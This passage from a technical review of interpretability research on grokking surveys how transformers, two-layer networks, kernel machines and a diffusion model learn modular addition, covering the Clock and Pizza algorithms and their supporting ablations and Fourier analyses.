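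*Deconstructing Grokking*, a learner's blog post, has by far the largest sample, with 29 networks. Twenty-five of them trained on 30 per cent of the addition table. Of these, 20 differ only in their starting weights and five only in which pairs they trained on. The other four networks had more data. Seven of the 25 had not generalised when training stopped at epoch 10,000, and the post attributes this to chance. The time limit seems a more likely explanation, because the mainline model's test loss was still dropping after epoch 10,000 and the network in *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* had not begun to generalise by then.

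Networks trained on more data generalised sooner, as in 2023. With the same seeds, a network generalised at epoch 9,000 when trained on 30 per cent of the addition table, at epoch 2,500 with 40 per cent and at epoch 300 with 70 per cent. No network trained on 20 per cent generalised in the time allowed.

Of the three projects, only this one gives figures for an ablation. Removing frequencies 12, 14 and 19 cut accuracy from 99 per cent to about 1 per cent, the same as guessing, while removing three random frequencies lowered it by only one or two percentage points. The post also reports that neighbouring numbers such as 5 and 6 sit side by side on the trained circles, but that can happen only at frequency 1. At frequencies 12, 14 and 19, the numbers next to each other on the circle are 47, 8 and 6 apart. The post describes the MLP as carrying out the addition formulas, but its tests only look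 for sines and cosines and do not examine how the network multiplies them.

| Work | Kind of reproduction | Networks trained | Embedding or neuron spectrum | Fits to single neurons | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells | Reanalysis of the released model | None | Sparse | 433 of 512 above 85% | Several, with figures |
| 575-lab | Reimplementation | 3 | Sparse | None | None |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | Same recipe, in Nanda's library | 1 | Sparse | About 85% of neurons fit well | No figures |
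| *Deconstructing Grokking* | Reimplementation | 29 | Sparse | None | Key against random frequencies |

### Modular addition as one group among many

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) was a more systematic attempt. Chan and Nanda had worked on the original paper, but Chughtai wrote the code and ran all the experiments. To find out whether networks trained on related tasks learn related algorithms, the three used tasks from group theory. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form the cyclic group C_p under addition modulo p.

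Four transformers were trained on the original task, addition modulo 113 (C₁₁₃), and four on addition modulo 118 (C₁₁₈). On average, the key frequencies of the C₁₁₃ networks account for 95.2 per cent of the embedding and 99.5 per cent of the matrix that maps neurons to logits. Waves in a, b and a + b at those frequencies together explain 92.1 per cent of the variance in the neurons, but the waves in a + b alone explain only 16.8 per cent. This is consistent with the messy individual neurons of the mainline model. Removing the waves in a + b raised the loss to 9.4, much worse than guessing. The results for C₁₁₈ are similar, so the modulus does not have to be prime.

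The opposite ablation, which discards everything except the key waves in a + b, gave worse results than it had in 2023. It should do no harm if the formula is right, and Chughtai and colleagues write that it does not affect performance. However, in their averages for the cyclic groups, the loss rose from 2.7 · 10⁻⁷ to 0.021 for C₁₁₃ and from 1.7 · 10⁻⁷ to 0.255 for C₁₁₈. A loss of 0.255 corresponds to a probability of about 77 per cent for the right answer. In the mainline model, similar ablations had lowered the loss. One bad network out of four could produce such an average, but at least one of these networks must have relied on something that the formula leaves out.

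Their account of other groups replaces points on a circle with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle w_k a:

ρ(a) = ( cos(w_k a)  −sin(w_k a) ; sin(w_k a)  cos(w_k a) )

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives the addition formulas, entry by entry, and the result is a rotation by w_k(a + b). To score a candidate c, the network multiplies by the matrix for −c and takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the score is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The Clock algorithm is thus a special case of this method, with each frequency as a separate representation.

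The method also covers S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Its "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and each matrix's trace is one less than the number of objects the rearrangement leaves in place. The right answer therefore scores 4. A wrong answer scores at most 2, because two different rearrangements can agree on at most three of the five objects.

In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, which has no attention, two representations explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits: the standard representation and the sign representation, which only distinguishes odd permutations from even ones. Removing the standard representation's matrices for the product of the two inputs raised the loss from 2.4 · 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Across 50 seeds, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many, and Chughtai and colleagues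 concluded that the general algorithm, but not the choice of representations, is universal.

Later work has challenged the first half of that conclusion. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Stander and colleagues (2024) also studied networks trained on S₅ and on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and found circuits based on cosets. A coset groups rearrangements that share a feature, such as where the fifth object ends up. Any weight that depends only on that position lies within the standard representation, apart from a constant. A network that sorts by cosets would therefore pass the same test of its weights as one that multiplies matrices. Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to reconcile the two accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the earlier research as having found no similarities across group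 tasks.

Transformers trained on modular multiplication now appear to use the Fourier mechanism too, though they first looked like an exception. They grok the task readily. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), all five did so modulo 97, between 20,000 and 64,000 steps after fitting the training data. Earlier work, including *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), had found that they use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* traces this to the order of the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. When the numbers were sorted by exponent, 496 of 512 neurons passed the 85 per cent threshold for a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and the embedding had just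 four key frequencies. The pattern appeared in about 80 per cent of seeds. The paper reports no ablations, so its evidence is limited to the spectrum and the neuron fits.

### Evidence the reruns do not supply

Several teams, at least two of them using their own code, have seen delayed generalisation and a sparse spectrum, usually with different frequencies each time. A bug in the 2023 code or a lucky seed can no longer explain these main observations.

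The embedding is not enough to identify the mechanism, because the Pizza algorithm would produce the same kind of embedding. The ARENA exercise reuses the 2023 tests, which keep or remove waves in a + b and so are poorly suited to detecting the Pizza algorithm's extra factor in a − b. The share of the logits' variance that the Clock formula explains would be more informative, but none of the three independent projects published that figure for its networks.

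## Two-layer networks, kernel machines and other learners

If a network without attention also learns sines and cosines, those waves can't be a side effect of attention, and only the nonlinearity can combine them. Several teams have trained such networks, and one has taught modular addition to a learner that isn't a neural network. All of them found periodic structure in how their learners represent the input numbers. It is harder to show that the learners also combine the waves in the same way.

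### Adding angles by squaring

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives an explicit formula for the weights of a network that adds two numbers modulo a fixed number. It appeared in the same month as the paper by Nanda and colleagues. It cites the 2022 post by Nanda and Lieberum, so the two projects are not fully independent, but they use different networks, losses and methods of analysis.

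The network has one hidden layer and no biases. It takes a and b as a single list of 2p entries, so each number has its own input weights. Each neuron squares its pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU, and the output weights combine the squares into one logit per candidate answer. Gromov trained it with plain full-batch gradient descent, minimising the squared difference between the logits and the one-hot answer. The network grokked with 49 per cent of the table for training and no weight decay, which matters for explanations of grokking that rely on weight decay.

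In the formula, each neuron has one frequency k and two phases, φ and ψ, which shift its waves along the number line. Its input weight is cos(w_k a + φ) for the first number and cos(w_k b + ψ) for the second, and its pre-activation is the sum of the two. Write A for w_k a + φ and B for w_k b + ψ. The activation is then

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Squaring cos A + cos B produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Since cos(A + B) equals cos(w_k(a + b) + φ + ψ), the neuron has added the two angles. The other four terms in the expanded square do not help compute a + b.

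The output weights get rid of them. The neuron's weight for candidate c is cos(w_k c + φ + ψ), and multiplying the useful term by this weight gives

½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ).

The phases cancel only in the first half, ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The term in 2A, for example, becomes ¼ cos(w_k(2a − c) + φ − ψ) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a + c) + 3φ + ψ), and the term in A − B becomes two waves with phases −2ψ and 2φ. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are random, each leftover wave is positive in some neurons and negative in others, so these waves nearly cancel in the sum. The term without a phase is the same in every neuron, so it grows in proportion to the number of neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) writes out the same sum with frequencies assigned to neurons in any order, and the wanted term is again the only one without a phase.

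The last step sums cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The sum is (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one, or 48 and −0.5 for p = 97, the modulus in Gromov's plots. No wrong answer scores close to the right one. The Clock algorithm has to combine several frequencies to avoid such near-misses.

The network therefore produces the Clock's logits in a different way. It isolates the angle of a + b only when the output weights sum over many neurons, and no single neuron computes a clean product of two waves.

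Trained networks come close to this formula. Gromov read the three phases of each neuron from its weights and checked whether the output phase equalled the sum of the two input phases. The differences clustered strongly around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Gromov also used the inverse participation ratio to measure how closely a neuron's input weights follow a single wave. This ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of the weights' Fourier coefficients, after they are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. One dominant coefficient gives a value near 1, while 100 equal ones give 0.01. The network's average ratio rose from the start of training, and faster once the network began to generalise. It ended somewhat below the formula's value, and more data or longer training narrowed the gap.

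The trained networks reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula requires, because training can adjust the phases so that the leftover terms cancel more completely than random phases allow. When Gromov took the Fourier transform of the logit for the answer 6, the trained network showed only the pattern for a + b = 6, while the formula also showed faint traces of 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6.

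This match is better evidence of a mechanism than a circle in an embedding. The network has only two weight matrices and a squaring step, so anyone who knows the weights can work out what it does by algebra, without the unexplained computation that remained in the transformer's MLP. The evidence is limited, though, because Gromov shows the match mostly in plots and averages and reports no fraction of variance explained and no ablations.

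The formula also works for a² + b² modulo p if a and b are replaced with their squares in the input weights, and Gromov found that trained networks learn such weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which Gromov co-wrote, extends the comparison to sums of four numbers modulo 11. A 5,000-neuron network trained on half the data grokked, and its average inverse participation ratio rose steadily as its neurons became periodic. Gromov also found that the original weights work with a ReLU if the network is wider, but has no proof of this.

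### Why a plain network uses every frequency

A network could add correctly without sinusoidal weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes one that has a separate pair of neurons for each cell of the addition table. For the cell (5, 6), one neuron contributes (x + y)²/4 and the other contributes −(x − y)²/4, where x is 1 if the first number is 5, y is 1 if the second is 6, and both are otherwise 0. The sum is x · y, which is 1 only for that cell. The network gets every cell right, and its weights are spread over the entire Fourier spectrum. It needs 2p² neurons, or 10,082 for p = 71.

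Morwani and colleagues use the margin to explain why training produces waves instead. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, measured on the input pair where that lead is smallest. A network can always increase its margin by making its weights larger, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019) connects the margin to training by showing that, as the penalty on weight size shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest possible margin.

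Morwani and colleagues prove what that best network looks like. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, squared activations, no biases and separate input weights for a and b. The modulus is a prime above 2, the training data are the entire table, and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. They measure its size by taking the length of each neuron's list of weights, cubing these lengths, adding them up and taking the cube root, which they call the L₂,₃ norm. At a norm of 1, the largest possible margin is

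√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

and every network that reaches it has two properties. Each active neuron's input and output weights are cosines at a single frequency, with an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases. And every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. The best possible network is thus a version of Gromov's.

Each neuron uses only one frequency because dividing its weights between two would make it contribute less to the right answer. Its contribution at each frequency is proportional to the product of the amplitudes of its weights for a, for b and for the output, and the limit on its size applies to the sum of the squares of these amplitudes. Splitting that sum equally between two frequencies divides every amplitude by √2, so each product falls to about 35 per cent of its single-frequency value, and the two together give only about 71 per cent.

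The network as a whole needs every frequency to maximize its margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. Neurons of any frequency give the correct answer the same average lead over the wrong ones, so the margin is largest when all the wrong answers score equally. This happens only if all frequencies are present in equal strength.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Morwani and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons with p = 71. With squared activations and a penalty on the L₂,₃ norm, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all of each neuron's input weights lay at one frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary squared-weight penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, neurons had about 90 per cent of their power at one frequency. Both networks spread their neurons almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. The cell-by-cell network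 needs far more than 500 neurons, so the experiments couldn't have produced it and only the proof rules it out.

The mainline transformer used five of 56 frequencies, while the plain 256-neuron network that Nanda trained in 2022 used all 56. Width doesn't explain the difference, since the theorem requires 448 neurons at p = 113 and the transformer's MLP has 512. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* suggests that the difference comes from the architecture. Plain networks with one-hot inputs use every frequency, but adding either another hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a few, and that number grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

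A plausible reason is how weight penalties grow with the size of the weights. If all of a quadratic neuron's weights double, its output grows eightfold, and so does its share of the cubes in the L₂,₃ norm. Spreading the computation over many neurons and frequencies therefore doesn't increase the penalty. The same holds in a plain ReLU network, where doubling the weights makes both the output and the ordinary squared penalty four times as large. With a trainable embedding, the output grows eightfold but the penalty still grows only fourfold, so using a few frequencies strongly incurs a smaller penalty than using many weakly. This argument is informal and not part of the theorem. The theorem also assumes training on the full table, so it can't explain why a network trained on only part of it generalises.

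### A network with 24 neurons

Pearce and colleagues' network, with p = 67, also lacks attention but uses only frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. It has 24 neurons, too few for each of the 33 frequencies to have its own. It needs a factored matrix to generalise, and this matrix also gives it a trainable embedding.

To find out how the network works, Pearce and colleagues first trained an easier version, with a fixed embedding that places the numbers on a circle, and trained only the weights after it. Five ReLU neurons, with 20 weights in total, were enough for perfect accuracy. The neurons' input directions spread evenly around a circle, and from one neuron to the next the output direction turns twice as far as the input direction. Gromov's phase rule predicts this doubling. Both numbers go through the same input weights, so φ equals ψ, and the output phase φ + ψ is 2φ.

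If lines join the neurons in order of their input directions, the output directions form a star. Pearce and colleagues found the same stars in the 24-neuron network when they sorted its neurons by frequency. The neurons of frequency 7 formed their star as the test loss began to fall again after a plateau at 45,000 steps. The team concluded from plots, without fits or ablations, that the trained network uses the same algorithm as the five-neuron one.

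Sharing the input weights does change the logits. When φ equals ψ, the phase φ − ψ is zero, so the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c no longer cancel across neurons. They survive next to the wanted term:

½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2b − c)) = cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

Pearce and colleagues derive the right-hand side in an appendix, for neurons that square their input. The wave still peaks at the right answer, but its height now depends on the difference between a and b. When they differ by 5, the height is 0.97 at frequency 26 and 0.005 at frequency 7, so frequency 7 contributes almost nothing and the network has to rely on the other frequencies.

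In both Gromov's network and this one, each neuron has a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its input phases. Gromov's network produces the Clock's logits, but this one produces logits with an extra factor, much like those of the Pizza algorithm, which has |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| in place of the square. A Fourier transform of the weights would show sparse neurons in both networks, and the difference is visible only in the phases or the logits.

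### A learner that is not a neural network

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a kernel machine to do modular addition. A kernel machine uses a fixed function, the kernel, to measure how similar a new input is to each training input, and predicts by adding up coefficients weighted by these similarities. Linear algebra directly gives coefficients that fit the training data exactly. An ordinary kernel machine fails at this task. With one-hot inputs, the similarity of two pairs depends only on whether they have the same first number or the same second number, so 5 + 6 is no more similar to 4 + 7, which has the same sum, than to any other pair that differs in both positions.

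Mallinar and colleagues used a recursive feature machine, which adds a 2p × 2p feature matrix M to the kernel. One of their kernels is (xᵀMx′)², where x and x′ are two inputs, so M sets how much each pairing of an entry of x with an entry of x′ counts towards their similarity. M starts as the identity matrix, which makes the first round an ordinary kernel machine. After each fit, the algorithm calculates how sensitive each logit is to each of the 2p input entries. For every pair of entries, it multiplies the two sensitivities, sums the products over the logits and averages the sums over the training examples. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), and its matrix square root becomes M in the next round.

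With p = 61, the test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely changed for about eight rounds. Then the accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent. The training loss was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the rise. The training used neither gradient descent nor weight decay.

The feature matrix shows what changed. Its diagonal blocks, which compare a with a and b with b, contain almost no structure. The block that links a to b is circulant, meaning that each row repeats the row above it, shifted one place to the right and wrapped around at the end. If the first row of a 5 × 5 circulant matrix is (r, s, t, u, v), the second is (v, r, s, t, u). Each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, so 61 values fix all 3,721 entries of the block. (In a mirror-image version the rows shift to the left and each entry depends on the sum. Mallinar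 and colleagues call both kinds circulant.)

A circulant matrix acts on each Fourier frequency separately. Multiplying it by a wave of frequency k gives another wave of frequency k, possibly rescaled or shifted, and its effects on all the frequencies determine the matrix completely. But a circulant matrix can involve every frequency, so stripes in a feature matrix don't mean that the learner has picked a few key frequencies. Four directions, the cosine and sine of one frequency for each of the two input numbers, would be enough to solve the task, but the matrices that Mallinar and colleagues found use many more.

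They also tested whether the circulant structure is enough on its own. They filled a circulant block with random numbers and used the resulting matrix to transform the inputs to an ordinary kernel machine, which can't learn features. The kernel machine generalised, and did better than the recursive feature machine that had to find its own matrix. The transformation also helped neural networks. With 17.5 per cent of the table for training, networks with transformed inputs reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while those with one-hot inputs had not done so after 3,000. This intervention shows that almost any circulant matrix works, whatever its mix of frequencies, which a picture of a trained matrix could not show.

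Neural networks develop similar stripes on their own. Mallinar and colleagues trained a quadratic network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and multiplied the transpose of its input weight matrix by the matrix itself. The product has circulant blocks and correlates at 0.955 with the square root of the network's AGOP. For multiplication, the stripes appear only when the numbers are sorted by their exponents, a reordering that *The Discrete-Log Clock* later applied to transformers.

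It is less clear that the kernel machine uses the same algorithm. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes the same function as Nanda and colleagues' Fourier algorithm when that algorithm uses every frequency. But the proof uses the whole table as training data and a separate hand-built matrix for each candidate answer. The recursive feature machine learns a single matrix from part of the table. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that this learned matrix works for the same reason.

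The theorem also equates only the functions, not the steps used to compute them. The full Fourier algorithm transforms the two input lists, multiplies the results entry by entry and transforms back. By a standard identity, this gives candidate c a logit equal to the sum of x_i · y_j over all i and j that add up to c, where x and y are the two lists. A learner can compute that sum directly, without sines or cosines. All perfect learners agree on one-hot inputs, so the theorem is informative because it shows that the two functions also agree on inputs that aren't one-hot.

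Mallinar and colleagues propose two measures of hidden progress. Circulant deviation sums how much the entries vary along each wrapped diagonal of the block that links a to b, then divides by the sum of the block's squared entries, so it is zero for a perfect circulant. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the final one. In the recursive feature machine, both measures improved almost linearly over the early rounds while the test loss stayed flat. In the neural networks, alignment also improved early, but for addition and subtraction circulant deviation started to improve only after a delay. Neither measure could be used as a forecast, because circulant deviation requires knowing in advance that the solution will be circulant and AGOP alignment requires the finished model.

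They conclude that no general explanation of grokking can depend on shrinking weights or on a particular optimiser. That follows from the experiment, since a kernel machine groks without either. But a transformer may still grok because of weight decay.

### Other learning rules

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, used the same network throughout and changed how it learns. Their main network adds modulo 31 and has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The standard method trains it on 60 per cent of the addition table, using the Adam optimiser and backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss.

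They replaced Adam with eight other optimisers and also tried different learning signals. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer during training, and each layer learns from the difference between its activity with and without the push. In credit equalisation, every neuron in the first hidden layer gets a gradient of the same size, with its direction unchanged. Networks trained in all of these ways grokked. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, only memorised, as did those trained with a method that keeps just the sign of each gradient. The successful rules are fairly close to backpropagation. Even deep feedback control sends a filtered version of the loss gradient back through the network's own weights.

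Sager and colleagues checked the features by ablation. They ranked the 15 frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed some of them. The table gives average test accuracy over five seeds.

| Change to the input frequencies | Adam | Credit equalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 6 strongest | 86% | 69% |
| Keep 6 at random | 40% | 43% |
| Remove the 6 strongest | 19% | 46% |
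| Remove 6 at random | 62% | 71% |

Both networks depend most on their strongest frequencies, but the equalised network depends on more frequencies overall. In separate runs, the network with deep feedback control needed about nine frequencies to recover 95 per cent of its accuracy, while the one trained with Adam needed about seven.

To test for the algorithm, Sager and colleagues fitted the logits with waves in a + b − c. The fit explains 57 per cent of the variance for Adam, 42 per cent for credit equalisation and 90 per cent for deep feedback control. The first two figures are low compared with the mainline transformer's 95 per cent. They also report that the fitted waves alone classify every held-out pair correctly. This is weak support, because waves at all 15 frequencies can together reproduce any function of a + b − c, and any network that adds correctly must have its highest logits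 where a + b − c is zero.

Sager and colleagues' test for the Pizza algorithm is more specific. Adding waves with the Pizza factor to the fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits, so the networks' logits don't follow the Pizza formula. This agrees with Gromov's derivation, since these networks have separate input weights for a and b, and independent phases make the factor in a − b cancel. But the test rules out only the Pizza algorithm. Sager and colleagues conclude that every rule that groks recovers the same algorithm, which is reasonable if "algorithm" means any method that adds angles at several frequencies, but their evidence doesn't show that the hidden layers go through the same steps.

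Judging by the neurons' outgoing weights, the Adam network effectively uses about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer, and the equalised one uses 254. This difference affects how quickly the networks learn a new task. Retraining on subtraction took the Adam network 640 epochs and the equalised one 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 a new network needed. Much of the Adam network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task.

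### Adding letters in a diffusion model

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a diffusion model with attention, which produces images by gradually removing noise. Images of the handwritten letters A to W represent the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives an image for a, an image for b and a square of noise, and has to turn the noise into the letter for a + b modulo 23. The team trained it on 90 per cent of the pairs and kept (a, b) and (b, a) in the same split, so that it couldn't answer a test pair by swapping the order of a training pair.

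With one fixed image per letter and a single transformer layer, the model grokked. Its attention weights and the values they multiply are concentrated at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the pre-activations of the neurons after attention, single waves have largely disappeared and products of a wave in a and a wave in b dominate. Kim and colleagues then adapted the addition-formula test of Nanda and colleagues. The model has no logits to supply directions, so they ran it with the correct letter already in place and used the resulting activations to find directions that follow the answer's angle. For frequency 1, the pre-activations along one such direction are

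138,910 cos(w₁a) cos(w₁b) − 139,849 sin(w₁a) sin(w₁b).

The two coefficients differ in size by less than 1 per cent, as the formula for cos(w₁(a + b)) requires. The formulas explain 87 to 96 per cent of the variance at the four frequencies and at most 1 per cent at the others.

This result reveals more about the steps of the computation than most of the others. The products are present before the neurons apply their nonlinearity, where a plain network has only sums, so attention must compute them. In this respect the diffusion model is closer to a textbook Clock than the mainline transformer is, since attention in that transformer formed products at only two of five frequencies. However, the evidence consists of fits, and the team intervened only on the images, not on the frequencies.

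Those interventions come from a harder version with 256 handwritten examples of each letter. The original design failed to generalise here, even when Kim and colleagues made it wider. It generalised, with about 94 per cent accuracy, once they added a layer of neurons before attention. This layer sorts the different drawings of a letter into clusters. The new model removes the noise in 50 steps. When the team inserted a noisy image of a wrong letter early on, the model often still turned it into the right one, but from step 20 it never did. The concentration on a few frequencies broke down at about the same step, and the timings of the two changes were correlated across several moduli and a second set of characters (R² = 0.84). The concentration also broke down when the inserted letter was the right one and the model kept it, so the breakdown seems to mark the point where the model stops calculating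 and starts refining the picture.

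## The Clock and Pizza algorithms

Pearce and colleagues' 24-neuron network produces logits whose height depends on the difference between a and b. Transformers studied the same year showed a similar dependence, which led to the best-known claim that similar networks compute the sum in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with ordinary attention to transformers with fixed attention weights. They concluded that those with ordinary attention mostly multiply sines and cosines, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this the Clock algorithm. Those with fixed attention weights average two points on a circle, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

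Zhong and colleagues, all four at MIT, presented the work as an oral at NeurIPS. Later papers have kept the distinction between Clock and Pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites them as two solutions to one task, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still names the Clock as the standard transformer's mechanism. However, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the two are the same algorithm.

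### Two models that differ in their attention

The networks add modulo 59, so there are 3,481 input pairs. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of them for 20,000 full-batch epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2. They chose a small modulus and a large training set to save time. Nanda and colleagues had seen no grokking when training on this large a share of the pairs, so Zhong and colleagues were studying the finished algorithm, not the delay before it appears.

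The default transformer has the same dimensions as the mainline model, but its input has no equals sign, so the logits come from the position of the second number. The team repeated the main experiment with an equals sign and got very similar results.

Model B is this transformer with ordinary attention. In Model A, every attention weight is 1, whatever the inputs. Each head then only adds a function of a to a function of b, so attention can't multiply the two functions. Apart from a skip connection, Model A is a plain ReLU network applied to the sum of the two embeddings.

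Both models place the numbers on clean circles, so their embeddings alone don't tell them apart.

### Averaging two points on a circle

The Clock adds the angles of the two points. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway along the straight line between them. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b. By the standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines, the midpoint is

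½ (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = cos((α−β)/2) · (cos((α+β)/2), sin((α+β)/2)).

The right-hand side is a number multiplied by an arrow of length 1 that points at half the angle of a + b. The number depends only on the difference between a and b, and its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the number is negative, the midpoint lies in the direction opposite to the arrow.

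Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a clock face. Six pairs of hours add up to 5 modulo 12. The midpoints of 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 12 + 5 lie in the direction of the hour hand at half past two, and those of 11 + 6, 10 + 7 and 9 + 8 lie in the direction of the hour hand at half past eight. All six midpoints are on one line through the centre. Each of the other sums has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices, with two opposite slices for each sum.

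To find the sum, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on and ignore which side of the centre it is on. It also has to double the angle, because the arrow points at only half the angle of a + b. Absolute values do both jobs. Write r for cos(w_k(a−b)/2) and t for w_k(a+b)/2, so that the midpoint is (r cos t, r sin t). Then

|r cos t| − |r sin t| = |r| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |r| cos 2t = |r| cos(w_k(a+b)).

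The approximation is exact when t is a multiple of 45 degrees, and |cos t| − |sin t| differs from cos 2t by at most about 0.17. The same calculation with both axes rotated by 45 degrees gives |r| sin(w_k(a+b)). A ReLU layer can compute the absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

From there the Pizza algorithm continues like the Clock. The output weights multiply the two results by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) and add them, which gives the logit

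|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first factor sets its amplitude, which is 1 when a equals b and close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

Trained networks use more than two absolute values per wave. Zhong and colleagues read the weights of a plain network with two hidden layers and found 44 neurons serving one of its circles. When they fed points at angle t into these neurons, the weighted sum for one output direction was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), which again doubles the angle and adds a fixed shift. The ReLU in the second hidden layer had almost no role. Removing it left accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss from 6.20 · 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 · 10⁻⁷. Yip and colleagues later described this kind of sum over many neurons as numerical integration.

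The factor in a − b does not depend on these details. The same team prove that any weighted sum of the two points' coordinates has cos(w_k(a−b)/2) as a factor if it treats a and b alike. They therefore identify the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits rather than by one particular circuit, so two networks with quite different neurons can both count as Pizzas.

### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

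Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The sums 17 + 17 and 30 + 4 both equal 34, but they have very different heights in the Pizza algorithm. The two points coincide for 17 + 17, so the height is 1 on every circle, while the height for 30 + 4 is much lower.

| Frequency | Angle between 30 and 4 | Height of the wave for 30 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 176.9° | 0.03 |
| 3 | 115.9° | 0.53 |
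| 44 | 140.3° | 0.34 |

At frequency 17 the midpoint is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. The right answer's logit is 0.027 and the other 58 logits lie between −0.027 and 0.027, so a little noise can make a wrong answer's logit the largest. The Clock doesn't have this problem, because its wave has the same height for every pair.

The other two circles help, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. With the three circles weighted equally, 34 still scores 0.07 higher than the wrong answer 54, but for 17 + 17 the margin is 1.06.

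Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the embedding. With only one circle left, Model A got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. Model B got 100 per cent right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

Model A also has a more specific remedy. Each of its main circles comes with a second one at twice the frequency, which the paper calls an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between the points, so numbers that were about 180 degrees apart are now about 360 degrees apart, which makes them neighbours. The midpoint on this circle is

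cos(w_k(a−b)) · (cos(w_k(a+b)), sin(w_k(a+b))).

It already has the full angle of a + b, so no absolute values are necessary. Its contribution to the logit is

−cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

For 30 + 4 with k = 17, the height −cos(w_k(a−b)) is 0.999, nearly the maximum, where the main circle fails. For 17 + 17 it is −1, so the accompanying circle lowers the combined height and has to be weaker than the main one. A calculation not in the paper shows that if the accompanying circle has 0.42 times the weight of the main one, their combined height stays between about 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair. That is much closer to the constant height of a Clock.

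In Model A, this formula explains 97.2 to 97.7 per cent of the variance when only an accompanying circle is left in the embedding. But the finished network hardly relies on these circles. On their own they give an accuracy of 16.7 per cent, and removing them lowers the network's accuracy only to 99.7 per cent. The three main circles alone gave a lower figure, 91.4 per cent, perhaps because that test also discarded everything else in the embedding. In another network with constant attention, removing an accompanying circle after 600 epochs lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. The team conjecture that accompanying circles form early to correct the errors on opposite inputs, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

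### Evidence that the two models differ

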